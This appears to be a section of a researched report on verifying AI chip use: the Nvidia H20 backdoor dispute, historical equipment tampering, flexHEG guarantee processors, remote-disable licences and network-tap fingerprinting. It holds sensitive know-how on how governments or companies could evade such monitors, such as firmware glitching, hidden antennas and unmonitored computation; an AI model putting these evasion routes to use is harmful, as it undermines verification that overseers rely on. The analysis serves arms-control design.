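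The regulator also cited unnamed American AI experts, and its account of what they said depends on the translation. In Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" had matured. In the press version that the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduced, they had revealed that the chips already "have location tracking" and could be shut down remotely. Xinhua's wording was partly right, since researchers had already demonstrated location verification on the H100. The other wording is a claim about chips that Nvidia was selling. To support it, the regulator would have needed to identify a circuit, a piece of firmware or a message that a chip had sent, but its statement identified none of these.

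Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It expanded on this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. Nvidia noted that some American policymakers wanted to require hardware that could disable chips without the owner's consent. It compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and argued that hackers would find and use any such function. It distinguished built-in controls from optional software that the customer knowingly installs.

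Its historical example was the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device that the National Security Agency (NSA) promoted. The US government was to hold copies of the keys so that it could read messages when the law allowed. Researchers found serious flaws, and customers did not trust it. The comparison suits a remote disable, because both create a single secret that gives access to every device. It suits a location check less well, because a stolen location key would only let a thief lie about where a chip was, whereas the Clipper keys let their holder read private messages.

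Few independent experts commented on the accusation in any detail, and they gave it little support. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, repeated the charge without adding evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the press he was sceptical that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor and pointed to the lack of detail in the announcement. A reader quoted his remark in a comment under Schneier's post.

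Other readers there raised practical difficulties. An AI chip sits inside a server and normally has no network connection of its own, so a shutdown order would have to pass through equipment that the Chinese owner controls. The owner could stop the order by blocking outside connections. A chip could be designed to stop working whenever it lost contact with its maker, but that would be easy to notice because chips in isolated data centres would fail. A buyer could also grind down a sample of chips layer by layer and look for differences between them.

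### What Chinese companies bought

Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s after the American block ended. Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the chip. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the warnings were strongest for government and national security work. This went further than an ordinary security review because it affected purchases before the regulator had published any finding.

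In December 2025 Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Blackwell. Analysts doubted that Beijing would let companies buy it, TRT World reported. The administration later approved sales to Chinese customers case by case. By August 2026 Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. On its November earnings call, the company said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland.

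It is hard to say how much of the drop in sales the backdoor accusation caused. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and Cambricon, and Transformer cites reports of plans to triple the country's output of AI chips in a year. A security warning helps those suppliers whether or not the danger is real. The accusation may also have been meant to gain leverage with Washington or to warn against the tracking bill. American licensing rules and pressure from Congress also reduced sales.

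The demand for smuggled chips suggests that many commercial buyers were less worried than the regulator. They bought H100s and later models that American law was meant to keep from them, made by the company accused of building in a remote shutdown. A military laboratory might judge the risk differently, because it would suffer most if its chips stopped in a crisis.

### Crypto AG and the intercepted routers

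Whatever its motives, Beijing had good reason to know that spy agencies can rig equipment sold to other countries. For decades Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on internal histories by the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, revealed that the two agencies had secretly bought the company in 1970. They had it sell machines with encryption that looked strong but that they could break. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018.

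Buyers could open these machines, and some were suspicious of them. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the secret owners. According to the Post, Iran soon resumed buying the machines. The Soviet Union and China were never customers, apparently because they distrusted the company's ties to the West.

The case also weakens one of the technical objections to the H20 accusation. Monitoring a Crypto AG machine's network traffic would not have revealed any secret transmissions, because the flaw was in the customers' own messages. An owner who looked only for strange transmissions could likewise miss a backdoor in an AI chip that, for instance, weakened the encryption protecting a customer's data.

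In the second precedent, the NSA tampered with equipment without the maker's involvement. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists many of the agency's documents in 2013. In one of them, a June 2010 report that Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014), an NSA manager described how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets. They took the shipments to a secret location, installed devices that would contact the agency, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed staff opening a box from the American network equipment maker Cisco. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama.

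Nvidia's denial therefore cannot settle the matter, even if it is entirely honest. The company can answer for its designs, but somebody else could alter a server after it leaves the factory. A Chinese buyer could reduce that risk by comparing delivered equipment with samples obtained by another route. The Crypto AG case points to a different danger, that the maker itself builds the same weakness into every unit, and comparing samples would not help with that. The H20 is slightly more open to this suspicion than other chips, because Nvidia made it for China and a hidden function in it would have harmed few customers elsewhere.

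Both cases show that American agencies have been willing and able to subvert exported equipment, which makes the accusation more plausible, but neither is evidence about the H20 itself. The accusation will be no more than plausible until someone finds a backdoor in the chip. Crypto AG was a small private company whose owners could keep a secret. Nvidia is among the largest companies in the world and sells to hospitals, carmakers and governments, so the discovery of a backdoor would lose it far more business than its sales in China. It therefore has a strong interest in refusing to cooperate, though a government might not give it the choice.

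China's intelligence services might have found something and kept quiet, to protect their methods or to feed false data through the backdoor, but that reasoning would make any accusation impossible to refute. Iran's complaints about inspectors' cameras raised the same problem, because no test by the inspectors themselves could have answered them. American officials have used a similar argument against Huawei's network equipment, treating what Beijing could require of the company as sufficient reason for restrictions.

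### Who designs the check, who reads it and what for

Arms-control verification checks whether countries are keeping an agreement, but China has never agreed to keep Nvidia's chips out. The United States made the export rules alone, to deny China computing power, and uses the location checks to find out who is evading them.

The monitored side is usually a company in a third country, such as a Malaysian cloud provider. It owns the chip and can read the code Nvidia has published for the program on its server. It can also save the program's output to a file to see what data will be sent out. That gives it some certification, more than Iraq had when the UN inspectors' equipment arrived in sealed cases. But it cannot examine the circuits that hold the key, and Nvidia decides whether a chip passes. Only the American government has a right to the audit. Chinese officials have no equivalent service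 for checking whether an American company has moved its chips.

A location check would add little for chips sold lawfully to China. A reply from an H200 in Shanghai would show that the chip was where its licence allowed. If the landmark servers were close enough, the check could also reveal that someone had moved the chip to another city, perhaps to a military site. That information would be useful mainly to a foreign intelligence service, and China would have to let the servers contact chips inside its territory.

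In 1972, each superpower had satellites of its own to lose if it interfered with the other's. China would not face the same risk if it disconnected Nvidia's software, because it has no monitor on American chips that the United States could disconnect in return. The United States could respond by refusing to sell more chips. That is a real sanction, but only one side can impose it, and it is weak against a government that is already telling its companies to buy elsewhere.

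Supporters of the checks reply that Beijing and Nvidia have confused location checking with other functions. A landmark needs a signature and a time measurement, not access to the customer's model, data or software, and the check gives nobody the power to stop the chip. According to Transformer, neither delay-based location checking nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor. Security specialists told TRT World that engineers could build the check without weakening the chip or exposing a customer's confidential information. The measurement is also of little use for targeting, since it places a chip only within a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres.

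This reply is right about the minimal check, which collects very little data, but Fleet Intelligence collects much more. Its main purpose is to help operators run their machines, so it reports utilisation, power, temperature, memory bandwidth and the state of the links between chips. An analyst could use these figures to work out when a laboratory starts a large training run and how often it fails, which is the kind of inference that worries Daley. A customer in Malaysia might not mind Nvidia knowing this, but a Chinese laboratory probably would. Unless Nvidia offered the location check separately, the laboratory could not easily accept it without the other monitoring.

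A chip keeps working after a failed check, but Nvidia may refuse to sell the buyer more, as it did with Megaspeed after the blocked inspections. This penalty is much milder than disabling chips remotely, which some researchers have proposed as a treaty tool. But the users of a location check can make it stricter without changing the hardware. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wants every chip that leaves the United States tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

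Nvidia feared that tracking would drive foreign customers away, and some American critics of the bill expected buyers to turn to Huawei. So far, some third-country buyers seem willing to accept tracking. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with its Asian base in Malaysia, complained to Martin about another layer of compliance for honest customers, but said his company would install Fleet Intelligence at once if it helped those customers get approval for chips. In exchange, they would get access to Nvidia's best products. Washington has offered China no comparable exchange. Under the AI Overwatch Act, which Congress is attaching to the same defence bill, Chinese buyers would remain barred from buying even Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

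## Monitoring built into AI chips for a mutual agreement

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence serves one government's export rules. If the United States and China agreed to limit their own AI development, each would need a monitor on the other's chips that both trusted. The most detailed plan for such a monitor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a protective case with a small second processor that tracks the chip's work. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the plan, which grew out of an idea by coauthor David Dalrymple.

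In January 2024 the think tank CNAS published an earlier version of the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report dealt with threats to American national security and proposed operating licences that a chip's owner must renew. Aarne also co-wrote the flexHEG plan, which keeps the licences as an option, but he and his colleagues now ask what would persuade a rival to accept the device.

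### Inside the sealed case

A case, called a secure enclosure, holds the AI chip, all its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions going to and from the chip pass through the guarantee processor. It encrypts data leaving the case and uses a private key stored inside to sign statements about the chip's work, which is a form of attestation. Nvidia's current service attests to a chip's identity and firmware, whereas a guarantee processor could also attest to what the chip has computed.

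If somebody tries to open the case, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the key, much as in Sandia's sealed seismic stations, and the device can't sign anything afterwards. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that a case that only shows signs of tampering is enough for an agreement that checks past conduct, because an owner could not open many cases without being found out. A promise about future conduct needs stronger protection, because an owner who no longer cared about being caught could cut away the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. The case would therefore also have to destroy the chip if someone tampers with it, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses inside the chip. The plan keeps this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

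In its simplest form, the device only reports. The owner decides to make a claim, and the device signs it if it is true. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking any calculation that would take a training run over a limit. The owner, a single government or several governments together would set the rules, depending on the configuration.

Dalrymple originally proposed a more ambitious device, which would have enforced rules agreed on by many governments without reporting to anyone. No authority would have needed to know who owned a chip or where it was. He and his co-authors now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip can't detect what its owner intends to do with a result, and nobody could justify trusting a device so completely before it had been widely used. Inspectors would have to visit the devices from time to time, which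 would require a register of owners and locations.

### Following a training cap through the device

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and a Chinese company wants to show that its new model complies.

1. The company starts from a model whose adjustable numbers are random. During training, each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs.
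2. When a chip passes an intermediate result to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a signed record of the operations that went into that result. Petrie and colleagues call this record a receipt.
3. The processors add up the receipts. If three groups of chips contributed 4 × 10²⁶, 2 × 10²⁶ and 1 × 10²⁶ operations, the total is 7 × 10²⁶.
4. The devices sign the claim that the model took fewer than 10²⁷ operations and keep the exact total to themselves. American officials check the signature.

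If the company later trains the same model for another 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁷ and the devices can no longer sign the claim. Computing this total is difficult because chips constantly pool their results. If two chips both start from a model already trained for 7 × 10²⁶ operations, adding their full histories would count that work twice. The receipts therefore have to record where each batch of operations came from.

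In principle, this is the kind of filter Daley asks for, since the monitoring side learns only that the model is within the limit. The company could still try to bring in outside computation, for example by having another model write the training text on unmonitored chips and entering it as ordinary data. The receipts would not include the computation used to write the text. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem that they think engineers can probably solve. The company might also build one large system out of several separately trained models, each within the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system less capable and would set the limit lower to allow for it.

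A signed claim about one model doesn't prove that the company trained no other. To prove that, the receipts must account for everything the company's chips did, including idle time, and add up to the full capacity of its data centres. A lower limit requires more complete accounts. On the earlier assumptions about the site in Abilene, if the receipts left a tenth of the work unexplained, the company could complete a forbidden run within six months. With a limit of 10²⁴, 24 unexplained minutes of the whole site's time would be enough.

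### How rivals might come to trust the device

A signed receipt is only as trustworthy as the device that produced it, and each government will suspect a device that its rival designed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests several remedies, which the parties could combine.

The quickest way for both sides to vet a chip's security circuits is to examine an existing design. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for these circuits, and experts from both sides could question the designers about each choice. Commercial designs are less suitable because companies rushing to release their next chip tend to compromise on security testing. Even a published design may contain a weakness that no reader notices. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened two American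 encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

They expect the most suspicious governments to insist on a new design that engineers from both sides draw up together, as Britain and Norway did with their information barrier. An engineer who wanted to add a weakness would have to defend it to the other side's experts as the best available choice. They think joint work matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can sometimes prove that a program or circuit is correct but have no comparable method for a physical barrier.

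If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor for every device. The two processors would handle the same data, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The enclosures could also be nested, one from each side. Neither side could then forge a report alone, and other countries could trust the device unless the two makers colluded. The authors think the parties could bear the overhead, even if duplication raised it from around 5 to 10 percent. Duplicate processors protect less well against sabotage than against false reports, because a processor with a hidden fault could disagree with its partner at a chosen moment and stop the chip.

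Each side could also make the enclosures for the other side's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this exchange to the guarantee processor, because the side that made it could hide a flaw and use that flaw to restrict the other side's chips.

A good design also has to survive the factory. Aarne and Petrie would lock the machines that make guarantee processors to the approved design, and would keep cameras and representatives of the main blocs on site. They would have a separate organisation test every processor and assign each batch to a testing centre at random. Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and compare the chips inside with the design in great physical detail. If they sample a share p of all devices and somebody has altered n of them, then

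chance of sampling at least one altered device = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Altered devices | Chance that a sample of one in a thousand includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Such sampling suits a limit on training, because a large run needs thousands of chips. It does little to protect a secret model, since a thief might need only one altered device to copy it.

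### What the checks can miss

The table assumes that inspectors will recognise any altered chip they examine. Random selection among warhead detectors was limited by the same assumption, and an AI chip is far more complicated than the processors in those detectors. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to attack a chip between design and manufacture and the known countermeasures, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

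Tampering is possible at several stages. An attacker can hide a function in a block of circuitry that the chip's designer bought from another company. A factory can change the chemical treatment of a few transistors so that they behave differently without changing the circuit's layout. Someone can replace the finished piece of silicon before it is packaged. Reading the design would catch none of the later changes, and inspecting the factory would not reveal a flaw already in the design.

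Because no single technique is enough, Ilhan and colleagues argue for defence in depth, in which an attacker who gets past one check still faces others. Aarne and Petrie's production scheme follows the same logic. They think even an imperfect version would make attackers look for an easier way in, but nobody has yet run a chip factory under such supervision.

How much protection a device needs depends on the opponent. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. In a US-Chinese agreement the opponent is always a state, which has its own laboratories and controls the building. Ansari concludes that governments should ask for evidence of tampering, the standard the IAEA applies to its seals and cameras, rather than demand a device nobody can break into. By Petrie and Aarne's reasoning, that standard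 is sufficient for a device that reports but too weak for one that must enforce a rule against an owner willing to tamper openly.

### Lead times and the chips already installed

The on-chip mechanisms are a long way from ready. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 kinds of hardware mechanism and placed on-chip counting of operations among those that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were meant for finding faults, and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them. Petrie's design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would equal about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks would be hard to disable one by one, but no single enclosure would protect them all. A separate guarantee processor is easier to protect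 physically, but it would handle all the chip's traffic, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the functions to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before the previous generation of chips was no longer useful for training the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day chipmakers begin serious work, although Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. If the work began in January 2027, the process would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The CNAS report gave a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough.

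Governments can still introduce a new function by dealing with a few chipmakers. Ansari worries that this opportunity may close before the function is developed, because he expects the industry to become less concentrated over roughly the same period.

Old chips also remain dangerous for longer under a strict limit, since 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 40 hours. With such a limit, engineers would have to fit monitors to the chips already in use instead of waiting for them to become obsolete.

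The quickest way to do this is for the chipmaker to issue a firmware update that makes existing chips require authorisation at intervals. But only the chipmaker can sign the firmware, and an attacker with physical access may be able to bypass the signature check. Some chips will accept altered firmware if the attacker briefly disturbs the supply voltage during the check.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace the network card, which connects an accelerator to other machines, with a guarantee processor. This monitor could check the data passing through it without relying on the accelerator's own reports. Engineers wouldn't have to redesign the accelerator, but an owner could disconnect the monitor more easily, so the machine would need a sealed enclosure. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya also drafts a system that engineers could add to existing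 equipment, and invites specialists to point out its mistakes.

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips, using chipmakers' records, and recall some of the chips for refitting. They expect good coverage because a fairly small number of companies hold most of the chips, but they admit that a government could pressure companies to falsify the records.

### Reporting and enforcing

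A device that only reports gives the monitored side reason to fear espionage. The guarantee processor can see the data and instructions of a laboratory's most valuable work, and a hidden function could pass some of it on. The laboratory has some defence because reports must leave over its own network, where it can block them. According to Aarne and Petrie, the user would always know what claim the device was verifying and could refuse to make that claim. The monitoring side would notice the refusal, as the IAEA noticed when Iran took down the agency's cameras.

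If the device can stop the chip, a government might also fear that a rival would use it in a crisis to halt the computers of the country's companies, hospitals or armed forces.

Enforcement would be useful when chips send no reports. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that lets some of its chips "go missing", blames smugglers and uses the chips in a secret data centre. If every chip needed a licence that expires, the other parties could refuse to renew the licences of the missing ones. A government whose chips really had been smuggled would also benefit, because it could show that it was not using them by agreeing to have them disabled.

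A firmware update could turn a flexHEG device from a monitor that reports into one that enforces, because its guarantee processor sits in the path of the data and can block them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. Whoever signs the updates could then halt the chips by withholding one. Petrie and colleagues considered a permanent bottom layer of firmware that would restrict all later updates, but concluded that it is probably infeasible in early versions.

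A monitored state would therefore have to examine the update process as closely as the device itself. Petrie and colleagues think a device that verifies claims and has no mechanism for forced updates would best keep to the spirit of the original idea. But an owner could then decline to fix a security flaw that helped it cheat.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reports would probably also be more stable than one with enforced rules. With reports, a side that discovers the other cheating can abandon the limits at once. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly found a way around the device could race ahead while its rival's chips still obeyed the limit. If every party had to approve changes to the rules, the cheating state could also refuse to sign the change that would free its rival's chips.

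### Remote disable and the consent of several governments

Readers of Schneier's post about the H20 pointed out that a Chinese owner could block a shutdown order. An operating licence avoids this problem because the chip needs fresh signed permission to keep running, so if the owner cuts the connection, the licence eventually runs out. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

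The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also allows remote deactivation of chips, under Article VII. The agreement would rely at first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, while the parties developed tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms. The finer control these mechanisms provide would let owners use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The upper limit would forbid a new run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement.

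A state that accepts remote disable will want to know whose refusal can stop its chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could sign the licences. If n governments can sign and a chip needs m signatures, it stops once n − m + 1 of them refuse.

| Governments that can sign | Signatures a chip needs | Refusals that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 1 | 2 |
| United States and China | 2 | 1 |
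| Five governments | 1 | 5 |
| Five governments | 3 | 3 |

If only the two rivals can sign and one signature is enough, each can always license its own chips. The switch would work against smugglers whom both governments want to stop, but it would restrain neither government. If a chip needs both signatures, either government can shut down the other's AI industry. Two signatories have no option between these. Five could require three signatures, but the United States and China would each have to accept that three other governments could together stop its chips.

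Aarne and Petrie discuss the version with two signatures as a mutual veto. They don't expect either government to use it regularly, but a state that was falling behind could threaten a veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare this with the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and call their own version less explosive. Still, either government could carry out its threat overnight if the licences were short-term.

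Under a three-month licence, a state that decided to break the agreement could complete about five runs of 10²⁷ operations at a site like Abilene before the chips stopped, assuming nothing else in the device blocked the runs. A one-week licence would stop the state partway through its first run, but it would also let the rival halt every licensed chip within a week of a quarrel.

Two further provisions could make the power less alarming, the first of which concerns the rules in the firmware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that all the approving governments should have to sign each new set of rules, which would expire after perhaps three months. If the governments failed to agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so no single government could stop the chips by refusing to sign. With only two approvers, however, a majority is both of them, so either could still stop the chips.

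The other is a minimum set of uses that a chip would always allow, even without a valid licence. Small clusters could run any program, and larger ones could go on running models that the authorities had already approved as safe. Hospitals and offices could then keep their existing AI services if relations collapsed, while new large training runs would stop. This would remove much of the fear of sabotage, but if an approved model turned out to be dangerous, nobody could withdraw the permission to run it.

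### When the monitored side makes the chip

China's accusation against the H20 concerned an American-designed chip used in China. If China signed an agreement while its data centres ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips, it would have little reason to fear a hidden American switch in those chips, but Washington would have to rely on reports from Chinese hardware.

American officials would then worry that the device was giving them false readings. The manufacturer could keep copies of the signing keys, build a counter that missed some operations, or produce a special batch for the government. Glaser gave the same warning about warhead detectors that the host builds, and authentication was the hardest problem for the Trilateral Initiative, which let hosts make the instruments.

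Beijing would have the same problem in the United States, where the largest data centres run on chips that American companies design. In a mutual agreement between two chipmaking countries, each government would therefore know its own hardware well and have good reason to doubt the other's. Certification would be easier for both governments and authentication harder, the reverse of the H20 dispute.

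Where the guarantee processor sits affects how well the two sides could share the work. If it is part of the AI chip itself, the owner can hardly detach it, and nobody can divert chips before the monitor goes in. But then the chipmaker also makes the monitor, and chip designs are usually trade secrets, so an outside audit is difficult. A separate guarantee processor could come from a factory that both sides supervise, and engineers could install it beside a Huawei chip as well as an Nvidia one. But it would be easier to remove, and China would again have a part that American engineers helped design next to its most sensitive computations. Designs that need no jointly trusted processor try to avoid this choice.

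Supervising production would itself be intrusive. Inspectors would have to visit every plant able to make AI chips to be sure that no chips left without the device. China would have to reveal its progress in chipmaking to the United States, whose export controls are meant to slow that progress. Chinese inspectors would need similar access to the factories in Taiwan that make most of the advanced chips American companies use. Vaynman's trade-off therefore applies to chip factories too, though the secrets there have nothing to do with any particular AI model.

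Inspectors would also have to keep monitoring the chip factories. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to make its own chips could leave even an agreement with enforced rules by going back to producing chips without the device. They expect this to happen gradually, which would give the other parties time to react, but only if inspectors were still there.

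## Network taps beside the chips

A guarantee processor is hard to introduce because both governments have to trust the same chip. A network tap can avoid much of that difficulty by copying the traffic on a data centre's cables and leaving the chips as they are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap for use between rivals. It would sit at the edge of the data centre and send the monitoring side only short fingerprints of the data passing through.

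### Six layers of evidence

Network taps are one of the six layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues want states to build up. For the computing that an owner declares, an inspector has to confirm that the models and answers came from the work the owner describes and meet the agreed rules. The inspector also has to make sure there is no undeclared computing, either in the spare capacity of a known data centre or at a hidden site. Each layer, fully developed, is meant to do all of this on its own.

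| Layer | Evidence | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions in the chips | Logs of the chip's own work | Smallest margin of error | Untrusted suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips send and receive | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
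| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| Intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted signals | A state may be able to act alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Some of the layers share weak points, though Baker and colleagues call them largely independent. Taps and sensors are likely to depend on a small computing facility that the two sides guard together, so a state that corrupted the facility would weaken both layers. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

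The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until engineers have made much more progress.

### At the edge or between the chips

A tap at the edge of a data centre captures the traffic entering and leaving the building, including customers' questions, the model's answers and commands from the staff who run the machines. A tap further inside captures what the chips send each other, which during training is a very large volume of intermediate results. Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre, and taps inside about 0.2 to 1.5 percent.

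The inner links are so fast that a monitor could probably record only a random sample of their traffic. On optical fibre, engineers can use a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light into a second fibre. This weakens the original signal, and it is uncertain whether the fastest links can tolerate the loss. Copper wires, common within a rack, have no equivalent. Cankaya expects that tapping them would need the help of component makers and at least a year of work before manufacture could begin.

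Internal taps are worth the effort because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. A good record of the traffic between chips could rule out a secret training run that depends on it. A tap at the edge of the network might show no sign of such a run until somebody tried to send the finished model out. The gateway that Cankaya and Kryś propose is an edge tap, designed mainly for data centres that answer customers' questions.

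### The gateway step by step

Suppose a Chinese company runs such a data centre and American inspectors monitor it. The building's only connection to the outside is through the gateway, which sits just inside the point where the company decrypts traffic arriving from the internet.

1. The two sides prepare random numbers in advance. Each side's machine locks in a number before either reveals its choice, and the machines then combine the two. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't steer the result.
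2. A customer's question arrives as a series of packets, small blocks of data with a header that gives details such as the sender and the destination. The gateway overwrites the parts of the header that a sender could choose freely, drawing on the shared random numbers, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. This makes it much harder to hide a message in the headers or the timing.
3. A hash processor turns the contents of a group of packets into a fingerprint of 256 bits, known as a hash. The same contents always give the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the contents.
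4. The chips answer the question, and the answer leaves through the gateway, which treats it in the same way.
5. The fingerprints, and nothing else, go to the inspectors over a separate fibre. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive.
6. The company stores the questions and answers and keeps an index of which records each fingerprint covers.
7. Later, the inspectors choose some of the fingerprints at random, and the company has to deliver the matching records to a separate checking facility. Computers there recalculate the fingerprints and run the model again on the same questions to see whether it gives the same answers.

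Cold War seismic stations could send readable, signed data because earth tremors were not secret. An AI company's network traffic is secret, so inspectors receive only a fingerprint of it, which commits the company to a record without revealing its contents.

A fingerprint can still reveal contents that are short enough to guess. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens. An inspector could calculate the fingerprint of every token in advance and look up each fingerprint as it arrived. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one very fast specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or calculating one fingerprint for a larger group of packets.

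For 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips working at full capacity, the company would also have to store up to an estimated 1,260 petabytes of data a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The inspectors would store up to 200 petabytes of fingerprints. The company's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than one percent of the cost of the data centre, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce this.

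### Why neither side has to trust the other's processors

Each side relies on its own processors and watches the other's. The inspectors need fingerprints they can trust, so they use their own hash processor. The company distrusts that processor, but it can use the splitter to see what the processor sends and can calculate the same fingerprints from its own copy of the data. If the processor added anything to a fingerprint, the two results would differ.

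The processor might instead signal to the inspectors by varying the timing or the light itself. To prevent this, a relay controlled by the company receives the fingerprints and resends them at its own pace. Because the inspectors have reason to distrust the relay, a second splitter behind it lets their processor confirm that the fingerprints came through unaltered.

The only parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as the splitters and the isolators that let light pass in only one direction. A splitter has no software or transistors, and either side could take one apart. The gateway therefore does not require proof that a complex chip is free of hidden functions, which Ilhan and colleagues found no single technique can provide. Glaser, Barak and Goldston similarly avoided trusted electronics when they proposed using bubble detectors to compare warheads.

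However, the splitters protect the company only against leaks through the fibre. A hash processor could contain a hidden antenna, like the ones Gellman reported in the relay stations in Iraq. It would pass every check on the fibre and have access to customers' questions and answers in readable form. The company would have to shield the processor and control everything connected to it, while the inspectors would want to be sure that the company had not tampered with it.

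### The checking facility

The gateway only collects evidence. The facility has to check whether the records are genuine, by rerunning the model, and decide whether the work they describe was allowed. That decision might be as simple as confirming that the model is on an agreed list, or as difficult as judging whether thousands of answers helped somebody design a weapon. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of the facility to others. According to Baker and colleagues, states still have to build the small, jointly guarded clusters it would need.

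To repeat the work, the facility needs the company's model and the customers' data, all on computers whose results the inspectors trust. The trust problem that the gateway avoids therefore returns at the facility in a more concentrated form. The facility needs an information barrier, as a warhead measurement does, but around machines far more complicated than an Apple IIe. It is small, because it handles only the sampled records and doesn't have to answer customers quickly, so both governments could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

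The computer that repeats the work doesn't have to be trustworthy either. Cankaya suggests in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a tap should pass on only the inputs, then compare the computer's results with the company's claim. A rigged computer could not copy the claimed answer because it would never have received it. But the tap would then have to be trustworthy, and Cankaya calls such taps a critical point of failure for both sides.

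### How many records the inspectors have to check

Inspectors could never repeat all the work of a large data centre, but a random sample can be enough, as it can for finished devices. If a share p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them, then

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one record in a thousand is false, so p is 0.001. A single check then has a 0.999 chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 3,200 checks all find nothing wrong is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, so the inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of catching the company.

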